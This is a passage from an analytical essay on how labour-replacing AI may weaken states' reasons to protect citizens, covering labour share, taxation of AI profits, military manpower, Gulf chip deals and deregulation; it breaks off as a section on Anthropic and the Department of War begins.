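Even an accurate measure of the labour share is not enough to show whether protection is worthwhile, because the cost of protection may also be shrinking as a share of income. When g and c are small, protection is worthwhile roughly when g times s exceeds c. In money terms, a 10% gain in effective labour is worth about a tenth of the country's total pay, so protection is worthwhile if it costs less than that. In the earlier example, income grows from 100 to 2,000 while total pay rises from 60 to 120. The labour share falls to 0.06, far below the break-even point of 0.21, but the gain from protecting workers doubles from about 6 to about 12. The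 state therefore has more reason than before to pay for protection if it still costs 2, but much less if the cost has grown with the economy to 40.

Different rights will fall on different sides of this line. Refraining from arbitrary arrest should cost no more in a larger economy, and human teachers would cost only about twice as much in this example, because wages have doubled. Income support fixed as a share of national income would cost twenty times as much.

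Yet even where protection still increases output, rivalry may no longer do much to enforce it. In the original economy, a state that refuses to protect its workers gives up nearly 4% of its output. In the larger economy, where protection still costs 2, it gives up only about 0.5%, a loss that a ruler who dislikes free speech might accept.

All of this assumes that rights help the state only through the work people do. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models a competition for power between state and society. In the model, states that keep competing with civil society become the most capable, while despotic states that dominate society end up less capable. This is a theoretical result, but if something like it is true, rights could raise the productivity of the whole economy, including machines. At a labour share of 0.1, a general gain of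 just over 1% would cancel the loss. The fall in the labour share therefore weakens the argument for rights most if free societies have no other advantage, such as being better at making discoveries or correcting their governments' mistakes.

### Selection among states that nobody can conquer

Rivalry has sometimes eliminated whole forms of political organisation. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states had competitive advantages over the alternatives. For example, they standardised weights and measures, and this more rational economic order went along with a greater capacity to wage war.

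A state with nuclear weapons seems much less likely to disappear because its output was 1.1% too low. North Korea has remained poor and extremely repressive while South Korea grew rich, and the North's nuclear weapons make an invasion very dangerous. No rival conquered the Soviet Union, which had thousands of warheads, but it still collapsed from within. Its economy had fallen behind, its republics wanted to leave, and its leaders lost control of reforms they had begun partly to catch up.

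The small number of states is another reason to expect weak selection. *The Self-Organizing Society* (2017) argues that selection works poorly on modern societies because there is no large population of them competing hard for limited resources. Governments can therefore get away with exploitative or ineffective management. As a remedy, the book proposes constraints inside each society, including representative democracy, rather than fiercer competition between societies.

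Nuclear weapons and settled borders lower the cut-off in the invented scores, so a state can be much weaker than the strongest and still survive. This protects good societies as well as bad ones. A free country with nuclear weapons could spend 2% of its output on rights that no longer made it stronger and remain secure. If selection is weak, rivalry gives rulers less reason either to protect their people or to sacrifice them to competition.

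A small disadvantage can still matter if it slows growth, because the gap then widens every year, as it did for the state in the basic-income example that paid out a tenth of its income. The protection that nuclear weapons give may also not last. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that states could use AI to dominate their rivals militarily. If one state learned to disable another's nuclear forces, small differences in strength could again decide whether a state survived.

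Foreign rivalry may also affect rulers' behaviour less than this line of argument implies. *War, Interaction Capacity, and the Structures of State Systems* holds that leaders always compete with opponents at home, and so try to maximise their resources regardless of how strong foreign competition is. If so, a ruler would have a reason to look after productive workers even without foreign rivals, and would lose that reason when the workers stopped being productive, whatever his rivals did.

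### Fear and imitation

Competition can change states without destroying them, because governments can see what happens to other states, or imagine what might happen to their own, and adapt in time. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance at Google DeepMind, made this argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Similarly, aircraft designers test wings in wind tunnels so that they don't have to learn everything from crashes.

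His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, was doubtful because Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and hardly chooses its housing policy for fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot and that this weakens selection, but he thought a warning about falling behind an adversary could still push almost any country into reform. He seems right that such warnings are powerful. But they can also be mistaken, or convenient for the people who issue them, so imitation driven by fear is a much less reliable guide to what makes a state strong than defeat in war used to be.

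Dafoe's best example is Japan, where a demonstration of foreign military power was enough to force change without conquest. The Tokugawa rulers, who governed for some 250 years, brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the skill was largely lost. The sea protected Japan from the consequences. Then in 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and heavy cannon to demand trade, and promised to return with more ships. After about fifteen years of upheaval, a new government sent people abroad to learn everything they could about Western industry.

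Japan's new government imitated other countries selectively. It introduced compulsory schooling in 1872 and conscription in 1873, but did not hold a national parliamentary election until 1890, when only about one person in a hundred could vote. It wanted literate soldiers and workers quickly, and was in much less of a hurry to give them a say in government. If a government today decided that it needed chips and data centres more than literate workers, the same urge to catch up would give it no particular reason to build schools.

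Statistical evidence suggests that competition makes states adopt new technology. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad (2021) studied the spread of twenty important technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about two centuries. Countries adopted technologies faster when power was less concentrated, meaning that a few states held less of the world's capabilities. Changes in concentration tended to come before changes in adoption, which makes it less likely that new technology caused the shifts in power, though a third factor could have caused both.

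Milner and Solstad's explanation starts with domestic resistance to new technologies. Existing industries ask for protection, and workers fear for their jobs. A government that feels safe may give in to them. In the formal model, a government may also find itself in a dispute with another country. Slightly better technology might change the outcome if the two countries are closely matched, but not if one is much stronger, because the weaker side would back down anyway. Close matches are more common when power is spread more evenly, so governments then have more reason to overcome resistance to new technology.

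The study fits imitation better than selection. Milner and Solstad cite estimates that foreign technology accounts for around 90% or more of technology-based productivity growth in most countries. Governments can buy a rival's machines without any state being destroyed first. But machines are easier to import than the institutions of the country that invented them. To illustrate the pressure leaders feel, Milner and Solstad quote Stalin, who said in 1931 that the Soviet Union was 50 or 100 years behind the advanced countries and had to catch up in ten or "go under". It built a great deal of heavy industry in those ten years, but it did so with the help of forced collectivisation and prison labour, and caused a famine that killed millions.

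The finding is hard to apply to AI. A world where the United States and China hold most of the advanced AI is a concentrated one, which should slow adoption in general. Milner and Solstad add that a few dominant powers can more easily agree to keep a technology from everyone else, as the two superpowers did with nuclear technology during the Cold War. But they set out to explain worldwide waves of adoption, not why particular countries adopt faster, so their result does not show how hard two leading powers will push each other.

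Even if competition speeds up the adoption of AI, it may not help the people whose work AI can do. In Milner and Solstad's model, opponents of a new technology have influence because the government values their support, but the government becomes more willing to overrule them as the world becomes more dangerous. This was probably good for most people when the opponents were canal owners trying to stop a railway. With labour-replacing AI, many of the opponents would be ordinary workers, and the same foreign pressure would give their government a reason to overrule them.

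## What AI does to the need for taxpayers and soldiers

A government can overrule its workers more easily if it does not depend on their taxes, but most rich countries still depend on them. *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), covers the OECD's 38 member countries, most of them rich. It gives these average shares of tax revenue for 2023, the latest year with final figures for every member.

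| Tax | Share of revenue | What it mostly falls on |
|---|---|---|
| Social security contributions | 25.5% | Wages |
| Personal income tax | 23.7% | Wages, pensions, business and investment income |
| Value added tax | 20.5% | Consumer spending |
| Other consumption taxes | 10.8% | Consumer spending |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9% | Company profits |
| Property taxes | 5.1% | Land, buildings and other wealth |
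| Everything else | 2.5% | Various |

Social security contributions and income tax add up to 49%, but some of that comes from pensions and investments. Wages supplied more than half of income tax in all 29 countries that could separate the sources, so taxes on work make up very roughly 37% to 49% of revenue. Consumption taxes bring in another 31%, and most people pay these out of wages or pensions. Companies pay 11.9%, slightly less than the year before. (Drago and Laine's figure of 11.5% for 2022 evidently comes from a different calculation, so the gap between the two numbers is not a sign of growth.)

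### How automation moves the tax base

When a firm replaces a clerk with software, the clerk's wage disappears, along with the income tax and social security contributions on it. The money goes to the firm's owners, the software company, or customers through lower prices. Governments often tax the owners' gains more lightly than they taxed the wage. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) argues that the American tax system favours capital over labour and has encouraged more automation than was efficient. It estimates that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by about 4% and the labour share by 0.78 percentage points. A government that relies on taxing wages is in effect encouraging employers to reduce its tax base.

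The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have a formula, which *Position* reproduces, for the most that a government could ever collect from labour. If s is the labour share, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax on it rises, the maximum as a share of national income is

s / (1 + εs).

With ε at 0.5, the government can collect at most 46% of national income when the labour share is 0.6, using a tax rate of 77%, and at most 9.5% when the labour share is 0.1, using a tax rate of 95%. A sensible government would stay well below these rates. Taxes on work now raise up to a sixth of national income in the average OECD country. No tax rate could raise that much if the labour share fell below about 0.18, which happens to be close to the break-even share of 0.21 in the earlier illustration.

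But a government can lose its dependence on workers without becoming poor. In the earlier example, the economy grows from 100 to 2,000 while total pay rises from 60 to 120. If the government taxes pay at 25%, raises 30% of national income altogether, and has no consumption taxes, workers supply 15 of its 30 in revenue before the growth and 30 of its 600 afterwards. The other 570 must come from the owners of capital, who now have an income of 1,880, so a tax of about 30% on that income is enough, compared with 37.5% before the growth. The government's revenue is safe as long as it can tax capital, but a 10% rise in pay, which used to add 5% to that revenue, now adds only 0.5%.

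*Position* also warns of fiscal crises, which are more likely if AI replaces workers without making the country much richer. If national income grew only from 100 to 110 and pay fell from 60 to 44, the same tax on pay would bring in 11 instead of 15, while more people would need support.

### The American labour share

In the third quarter of 2026, American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share since the series in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) began in 1947. A broader measure, the share of national income that goes to pay and benefits, is even lower, partly because it leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports, from Commerce Department data, that this share is on course to be less than half over a full year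 for the first time since 1929.

AI can explain only a small part of the fall in the labour share. The share held between 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), a report on a speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the US central bank. The year-on-year changes in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) imply that it has fallen by at least seven percentage points since then, with about 1.5 of those points coming in the past two years. The economist Gregory Daco, cited in Roytburg's *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (2026), thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

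American employers still need people. Over the year to the third quarter, hours worked rose by 0.2% and output by 2.6%. Pay per hour, after inflation, rose by 0.7%, while output per hour rose by 2.4%. Workers earned slightly more but received a smaller share of output, as in the example above, though on a tiny scale. Barr saw "relatively little displacement" so far, but also signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors.

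He thought much would depend on competition among AI companies. If AI becomes cheap and common, its gains will spread to small businesses and their customers. If a few companies dominate, more of the gains will go to their owners. Governments could tax widely spread gains more easily, because millions of shoppers and small firms are much harder to move abroad than the profits of a few multinationals.

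### Capital that can leave

A country that raises its tax on capital risks losing capital to a competitor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capital in a country earns 100 and is taxed at 30%. If the government raises the rate to 40% on its own and a quarter of the capital leaves, it collects 40% of 75, the same 30 as before, and the country loses the jobs that went with the capital. If all countries raised the rate together and only 5% of the capital disappeared, the government would collect 38.

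Kato and Loebbing (2023), in *Tax Competition for Automation Capital*, model how tax competition affects wages as machines improve. The governments in their model give more weight to wages than to capital income, and machines can do some of the same tasks as workers. When capital cannot leave the country, better machines benefit workers, because the government taxes away the extra return to capital and cuts the tax on labour. When capital can move between two countries, both governments tax capital less and labour more. They then keep these taxes unchanged as machines improve, for fear of losing capital, and wages fall. If the governments care enough about workers, technical progress makes the outcome worse by their own standards.

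Unlike the rulers in the intelligence curse, these governments still care about ordinary people, but competition prevents them from sharing the gains. The result still holds when the two countries differ in size, but it depends on some strong assumptions. In the model, the amount of capital in the world is fixed, so a closed country can tax it very heavily without discouraging anyone from building machines. A real government could not, so the model's contrast between closed and competing countries is probably too sharp. Firms in the model are also perfectly competitive, so they earn none of the monopoly profits that a leading AI company might.

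Profits from AI are especially hard to tax. A government can tax a robot's income at the factory where it works. Data centres stay put too, but much of the value of AI lies in intellectual property, which a company can assign to a subsidiary wherever taxes are low. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models a country whose AI belongs to foreigners. Even with a 15% robot tax, which is easy to administer, AI profits worth 13.1% of the country's output leave each year, and the government collects only 1.5% of output from the whole automated sector.

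The obvious remedy is for countries to agree on a common tax. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that capital taxes will require such cooperation in many cases, and that a lack of it will lead to tax havens and creative accounting. Rival great powers would find it hard to agree, since each may hope to attract the other's firms or fear that the other will cheat.

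Kato and Loebbing note that governments in rich countries, under pressure from globalisation, have spent about three decades shifting taxes from what can move abroad to what cannot. But the OECD's *Governments reforming tax systems to boost growth* (2026) found the average headline corporate tax rate broadly stable for the third year running. Some governments added surtaxes on banks and other very profitable industries. Many also kept or introduced tax incentives for AI, research and defence, which let them favour the firms they want most without cutting everyone's taxes.

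Tax competition could keep the older argument valid for longer. A government that cannot tax mobile AI profits still needs its workers' taxes, so it still values their cooperation. But workers who cannot easily move abroad are in a weak position, as the game of exit and voice suggests, and the government may tax them more. In 2024 taxes on labour pushed the average tax take in OECD countries to a record 34.1% of national income. The OECD (2025) attributes the rise in income tax to governments raising effective rates on labour to meet spending pressures.

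States that can collect AI profits are the most likely to stop needing their taxpayers, and the United States and China have the best chance of collecting them because the leading companies are theirs. Similarly, Andersen and Ross found that oil began to hold back democracy after governments took the revenue from foreign companies. A country that only buys AI from abroad may fall behind while remaining dependent on its workers.

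### A tax on AI use

Companies commonly charge for AI by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. *Position* proposes a surcharge on these sales. With a 10% tax, a company would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed. The cloud company running the model would count the tokens and report the tax due. If it could not verify the count from outside the model, it would apply a standard rate based on typical use, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's workings.

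A token tax is attractive mainly because a government would collect it where people use the AI. A company could not avoid it by moving its servers or patents, only by giving up those customers. Countries with many users but no AI companies would get some revenue, and their markets would give them some bargaining power. However, people can escape the tax by running models on their own machines, and the AI superpowers might block it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to a more basic difficulty in taxing AI, which is intangible and built into many different services. Tokens can at least be counted, although different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of them.

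The tax proposed in *Position* would, however, miss much of the automation that people worry about, because it would apply only to final consumption, so as not to discourage investment. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe would pay it, but an insurer using AI to replace its claims department would not. Value added tax would still apply to many of the things such firms sell. Exempting business use makes economic sense, but it means the tax would not replace the lost payroll taxes at the firms that cut jobs.

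A bigger problem is that revenue alone does not make a government depend on its people. *Position* warns that states living on AI taxes could neglect their citizens, and recommends that governments adopt a token tax before they lose their incentive to care. But a token tax would also raise revenue without requiring citizens to work. A state that collected enough from it might be solvent and still neglect its people, as an oil state can.

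Someone still has to buy the AI services, so the government has a financial reason to want people with their own wages or investments to prosper. That reason is much weaker for people who live on state payments. If the government gives a woman $100 and she spends it all on AI services with a 10% surcharge, it gets back about $9. Supporting her therefore loses the government money, though it might have other good reasons to do so.

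*Position* summarises Korinek and Lockwood as distinguishing two stages of an AI economy. At first, labour earns much less, but people are still the main consumers, so governments can rely on taxing consumption. Later, AI systems consume resources as well as produce them, and governments have to tax AI capital directly. *Position* confines its proposal to the earlier stage. In the later stage, governments would no longer depend on people's work or spending for tax revenue.

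### Whether the tax shift has begun

Governments would be growing less dependent on taxing workers if taxes on work fell as a share of national income in several large economies, without tax cuts to explain the fall, and governments made up the lost revenue from AI profits or the people who receive them. A fall in the share of national income that goes to workers is an early warning, but governments can respond to it for years by taxing wages more heavily.

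Tax data do not yet show such a shift. Income tax revenue rose in 33 of the 43 jurisdictions with figures for 2024 in the OECD's *Tax revenue context*, while corporate tax revenue fell in 22 and rose in 17. Norway's corporate tax revenue, most of which comes from oil and gas, fell by 2.2% of national income in a single year. A government that relied on a few AI companies could face similar swings, so it might want to keep taxing a broad population as insurance.

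There are faint signs that governments are relying less on wages for income tax. Between 2011 and 2023, the share of income tax from wages fell in two-thirds of the 29 countries with data, and the share from investments rose in 18. But governments in 18 of the 29 also collected more tax on wages relative to national income, though in many countries tax on investments grew faster.

Drago and Laine propose watching corporate tax, but its share of revenue has already risen in much of the world for reasons other than AI. The average across 135 jurisdictions rose from 12.3% in 2000 to 17.3% in 2023, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Tax revenue* (2026). Many of these are poorer countries with few well-paid workers to tax. A rise in a rich country would be stronger evidence of AI's effect, especially if the money came from AI firms.

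The effects of earlier automation on tax revenue also varied. Hötte, Koutroumpis and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Automation and Taxation*, found that before 2007 the spread of robots was associated with lower total tax revenue and lower taxes on capital, because labour income, capital income and output all declined. After 2008 the effect faded. An earlier version of the paper (2021) used data from nineteen European countries between 1995 and 2016. Robots did not simply shift the tax base from workers to owners, which is a reason not to assume that AI will. AI might also do much more of the economy's work than those robots did, so the finding does not guarantee that revenue will recover again.

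This evidence cannot establish what AI did to government revenue in 2026, because the OECD's last complete breakdown is three years old and its preliminary figures stop at 2024.

### Mass armies

Unwilling soldiers can do a ruler more harm than unwilling taxpayers, who cost him some money. Soldiers may desert or turn their rifles on their officers, so rulers who needed millions of them had a strong reason to keep them loyal. But for most of history rulers did not need armies of millions, and the great powers stopped needing them well before modern AI.

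In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected data on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000 to test whether technology explained the size of armies. In the nineteenth century, railways let states move and supply enormous forces, and armies grew. In the late twentieth century, missiles and other precise long-range weapons made large concentrations of troops less useful, and armies shrank. In their data, the French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the nation in arms, was not a turning point in the share of people that states mobilised.

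This suggests that the link between military service and the vote may depend on the technology of the time rather than being a permanent feature of war. The French argument of 1792, that men who risked their lives should help elect the government, became much more powerful once railways could carry a large part of the male population to the front. But the study measures the size of armies, not rights, and the vote spread in the same period as industry, cities and trade unions. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany also raised some of the largest armies in history from populations they controlled by terror.

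The history of countries that gave up mass armies is reassuring up to a point. Britain ended conscription in the early 1960s, the United States ended its draft in 1973, and France suspended peacetime conscription around the turn of the century. None took the vote away from the men it no longer needed as soldiers. Rights that people win as soldiers can evidently outlast the need for soldiers, which fits Acemoglu and Robinson's account of the vote as a lasting concession. But these countries still needed the same people as workers and taxpayers, and labour-replacing AI could end the need for them as soldiers, workers and taxpayers within a short time.

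### Military rivalry and schools

Armies also gave rulers a reason to teach people to read. France made primary schooling free and compulsory in the early 1880s, a decade after losing a war to Prussia. Many French people credited Prussia's schools with the victory.

Aghion, Persson and Rouzet tested whether this was a general pattern in *Education and Military Rivalry* (2012). They used data on European countries over about 150 years and on a larger group of countries since the Second World War. Countries facing military threats invested more in education. The pattern held when they looked at rivalries in a country's neighbourhood, which its own school policy is less likely to have caused.

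Democracy was associated with lower investment in education, other things being equal, but democracies increased that investment more strongly than autocracies did in response to a threat. An autocrat may therefore still build many schools. Under either system, people gain a claim to public provision when the state expands schooling, but an autocrat's subjects need not gain the vote along with it. In Japan, they at first did not.

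The mechanism depends on educated people being useful in war or in the economy behind it. Literate conscripts are better at handling complicated guns, and literate workers are better at making them. If machines do both jobs, the same foreign threat will lead a government to buy more machines instead of educating more people. *Superintelligence Strategy* similarly argues that wealth and population used to underpin a state's influence, but that access to advanced AI chips may come to define it. A government would still want very well educated recruits for its officer corps and a few laboratories, but it would not need to educate the whole population.

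### Drones, riflemen and occupation

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an online essay, applies the military argument to autonomous weapons. Armoured horsemen took years and a lot of money to train, which favoured aristocracies. Guns then made many ordinary men dangerous, so rulers had to take account of them. The essay predicts that power will depend more on good information and mass-produced smart weapons. Governments could then build military strength without popular support, and robot soldiers might follow orders that human soldiers would refuse.

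The argument's chronology is a weakness. As a commenter on the essay objects, longbows, pikes and early guns had broken the dominance of mounted knights by about 1500, but democracy did not follow for centuries. Another reader disputes the role of ordinary peasants, arguing that liberty grows when the most effective fighters come from a class that is large, skilled and rich enough to organise, like the heavy infantry of Athens. Athens also relied on its navy, which needed skilled rowers from the middle and lower classes. The number of soldiers would then matter less than how hard they are to replace.

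Ukraine has fought the most drone-intensive war so far and still needs soldiers. Both sides use drones alongside infantry, who still have to hold the trenches. In 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilisation from 27 to 25. It had barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, and it only opened the border to those aged 18 to 22 in 2025. A democracy under attack needed these men so much that it stopped them from leaving, as East Germany did to its citizens with the Berlin Wall for very different reasons. Drones with human pilots change which soldiers an army needs, but only much more autonomous drones could remove the need for soldiers.

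Winning battles with machines may not be enough to control a country, either. The essay's most persistent critic argues that the hard part of conquest is the occupation, which depends on legitimacy, the belief among the ruled that a government has the right to rule. Without some cooperation from the population, a conqueror can draw little power from a modern economy. Robots are no better than human soldiers at persuading people to cooperate, so states with popular support should keep an advantage in defending their own territory.

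Defenders of the essay reply that a conqueror may want only the mines and the land for its machines, not the people's work. The critic doubts that any number of robots could protect these from a truly hostile population, unless the conqueror was willing to kill or drive out everyone nearby. Much of the disagreement therefore comes down to how far a ruler would go. It also depends on the economy. The claim that conquest does not pay without cooperation is convincing while people run the factories and power stations, and much less so once machines run them. People could still cut cables and blow up transformers, but that would give a ruler reason to guard against them as well as reason to placate them. (Whether machines could also police a government's own citizens is a related question.)

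Great powers may not try to occupy each other. One participant in the argument imagines a war in which China wants to control the Pacific but not to occupy the American mainland. China would aim to destroy the American carrier fleet and the ability to rebuild it. The critic answers that such a war can limit a state's reach abroad without replacing its government, so it would not eliminate popular governments. That seems right, but it also means that a government's legitimacy would have little effect on who wins influence abroad, and having more good weapons might matter more.

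The reader who compares soldiers with the Athenian infantry describes two possible futures, in which either many people or only a few supply those weapons. In one, the decisive fighter is a young engineer with a drone, and armies need a large class of capable people willing to take risks for their country. A government would have good reason to give that class a future worth defending. In the other, the decisive figure is an executive with an enormously expensive AI model. Success would then depend on a few hundred powerful people in technology and several thousand exceptional engineers, and a government could concentrate on keeping them happy.

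## What states offer to attract chips, data centres and AI firms

Governments have begun to court the few people and companies that control AI. The intelligence-curse thesis predicts that they will do so in ways that harm their own citizens, and the deals of 2025 and 2026 allow a first test of that prediction.

States are competing for hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, based on company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Khan (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure rises from niche to global asset class* that the chip designer Nvidia arranged a $500 billion funding pool for AI infrastructure in August. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he had called six financing companies and none had turned him down.

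### Chips for the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies have plenty of energy, land and savings, but they cannot make advanced chips, and the United States controls who may buy them. In May 2025 President Trump visited Abu Dhabi for the launch of a joint campus of data centres. The US Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned size as 5 gigawatts, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. G42, the Emirati government's favoured AI company, leads the consortium. In return, the White House said, the Emirates would pay for data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates, and would do more to stop American technology from reaching other countries.

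Saudi Arabia launched its own AI company, Humain, the same month. Nvidia agreed to supply it with 18,000 advanced chips at first and several hundred thousand over five years. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 to each receive the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

Washington went further in July 2026, letting the Emirati government and approved companies, including G42, Amazon and xAI, obtain AI chips without licences, according to Freifeld's *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (2026). The Commerce Department cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the Emirates' role in the American and Israeli strikes that began in February, their trade with the United States and their investment of more than $1 trillion there. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran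 war with expanded access* (2026) describes the change as a reward for military aid.

Construction is still at an early stage. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reports that the first two buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus are complete, and their 200 megawatts are 4% of the planned total. Qatar may import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, 200,000 of them for American-run data centres, according to *Qatar’s 300,000 AI Chips* (2026), a blog post by the technology company iFynx. Those numbers are provisional because Washington has not published all the terms.

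The governments' announced conditions for the chip agreements concern security, investment and alliances. They do not require the Gulf states to hold freer elections or release dissidents. Rivalry with China gave Washington a reason to agree without such requirements, since a rejected buyer might have turned to Chinese suppliers. But the United States also sold weapons to these monarchies for decades without demanding political freedom. The agreements therefore show that states want compute very much, but not that AI has made them care less about people than before.

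### Zones and subsidies

Governments have offered investors speed as well as money. Chips lose value quickly, so a company that waits years for an electricity connection may have to fill its building with a later generation. Britain announced "AI growth zones" in January 2025, with faster planning decisions and better access to power. An American executive order that July directed agencies to speed up permits for large data centres, shorten environmental reviews and offer federal land. In its February 2026 budget, India promised foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell worldwide from Indian data centres. More than thirty American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax.

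These offers give residents less time to object to a project, and the tax breaks leave less money for public services unless the investment brings in enough revenue to offset them. The offers do not restrict anyone's freedom of speech or right to vote, and American voters have rejected some data centres at the ballot box.

A subsidy can also carry terms that help ordinary people. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for semiconductor factories in the United States, and the Biden administration required any company seeking more than $150 million to explain how it would provide childcare for its workers. Parents could gain because the factories the government wanted needed staff. A data centre employs few people once it is running, so a government trying to attract one has much less reason to ask for childcare.

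A state that subsidises a firm could ask for a share of the profits. In August 2025 the Trump administration turned grants promised to the chipmaker Intel into a stake of about 10% in the company. Such a stake can benefit taxpayers even if Intel's factories eventually need no workers, although nothing obliges the government to spend the gains on taxpayers.

### Looser rules in Europe and the United States

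Chesterman (2025) observed in *Silicon Sovereigns* that states outside the European Union were wary of new AI laws because they feared losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. The EU soon showed signs of the same fear. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. In November the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to the EU's digital laws.

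The omnibus proposed to delay the rules for most "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, could start as late as August 2028. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data and make it easier for companies to train AI on that data without asking for consent.

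The delay would leave job applicants without some of the law's planned safeguards, such as human oversight of software that can reject them, for up to sixteen months. The changes to data law would matter for longer, because they have no end date and a company cannot easily remove someone's data from a model after training. But the Commission proposed to keep the AI Act, including its bans on practices such as social scoring, in which an authority rates people's behaviour and treats them worse as a result.

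The American government has tried to override existing state AI laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI companies from state laws, arguing that differing rules could weaken the country in its competition with China. Republicans in Congress then proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision from a budget bill. In December Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order he also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered too burdensome, and criticised a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms.

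An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Colorado's residents did not lose that protection when Trump signed the order. The Senate vote also shows the limits of arguing from rivalry with China, since nearly all the senators who voted to keep the states' powers also wanted the United States to stay ahead.

The administration also asked the companies for voluntary commitments, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026 as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?*) Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for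 their internal controls are due a month later.

An auditor might protect the public from a dangerous model, and the government evidently does not believe that winning the AI race requires leaving companies entirely alone. But the accord is voluntary, so a woman rejected for a job by a biased algorithm would have great difficulty suing over a promise OpenAI made to the president. She may be able to sue under a state discrimination law.

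### What the demands mean for citizens

Some of what investors ask for also protects citizens, and some comes at citizens' expense. Much depends on how a government meets the demand.

| What investors want | Usual effect on citizens | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable contracts and safety from seizure | Protects them too | Little help if only investors can use the courts |
| Predictable policy | Often protects them too | Harmful if it locks in a bad policy |
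| Security against theft and sabotage of chips | Neutral | Harmful if it becomes a pretext for watching residents |
| Land | Neutral if nobody uses it | Harmful if residents lose homes or the chance to object |
| Electricity | Neutral if the company pays for new supply | Harmful if households share the cost |
| Tax breaks | Less money for public provision | Harmless if the project still raises revenue overall |
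| Permission to use personal data | Less privacy | Less harmful if people can refuse |
| Light regulation | Less protection from harm | Harmless if it only removes duplicate paperwork |

Secure contracts matter most for the older argument about rivalry. The merchants in Montesquieu's account could protect everyone only if a ruler could not treat merchants well while treating others badly.

### Separate courts for business

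Gulf states offer investors special commercial courts. Dubai set up a financial centre in 2004 with its own courts, which work in English and follow the common law, the judge-made tradition familiar to British and American lawyers. Many of the judges come from England and other common-law countries. Abu Dhabi has a similar zone that applies English common law directly, and Qatar also has a commercial court with foreign judges. Companies outside the Emirati zones can choose the zones' courts in their contracts, so an investor in a data centre need not depend on the ordinary local courts.

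The courts in the Emirates' financial free zones handle civil and commercial disputes, so a bank can sue over a broken contract before a retired English judge. The Emirates' criminal law still applies inside the zones, and Emiratis have very little political voice, since they can vote for only half the members of an advisory council and the rulers decide who may vote. The country has held the human rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor in prison since 2017, largely for what he wrote online.

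A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would let some data centres operate under the law of a foreign country, so a foreign customer's data could have legal protections that a Saudi citizen's data lacked. The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023) describes a future in which private cities and other organisations compete to offer different bundles of rights and services, but in the Gulf the state itself offers them.

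Some of the protection reaches ordinary people. Employees in Dubai's financial centre can claim unpaid wages in its small claims tribunal, and the centre has its own employment and data-protection laws. But most workers in Dubai, including most construction workers, have employers outside the centre and depend on the ordinary legal system.

Hong Kong is a harder test of whether a government can keep good commercial law while taking away political freedom. China imposed a national security law there in 2020, and the authorities later jailed opposition politicians and newspaper editors. Two British judges resigned from the city's highest court in 2024. One of them, Jonathan Sumption, wrote that the rule of law was profoundly compromised in any area about which the government felt strongly. Yet the loss of political freedom had not driven investors out by 2025, when companies raised more money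 from new share listings in Hong Kong than on any other exchange. Investors may have thought their own contracts were safe, or wanted access to Chinese companies enough to accept the risk.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

A company that a government needs could in principle bargain with it on behalf of people who have less to offer. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, came close to doing so in 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts.

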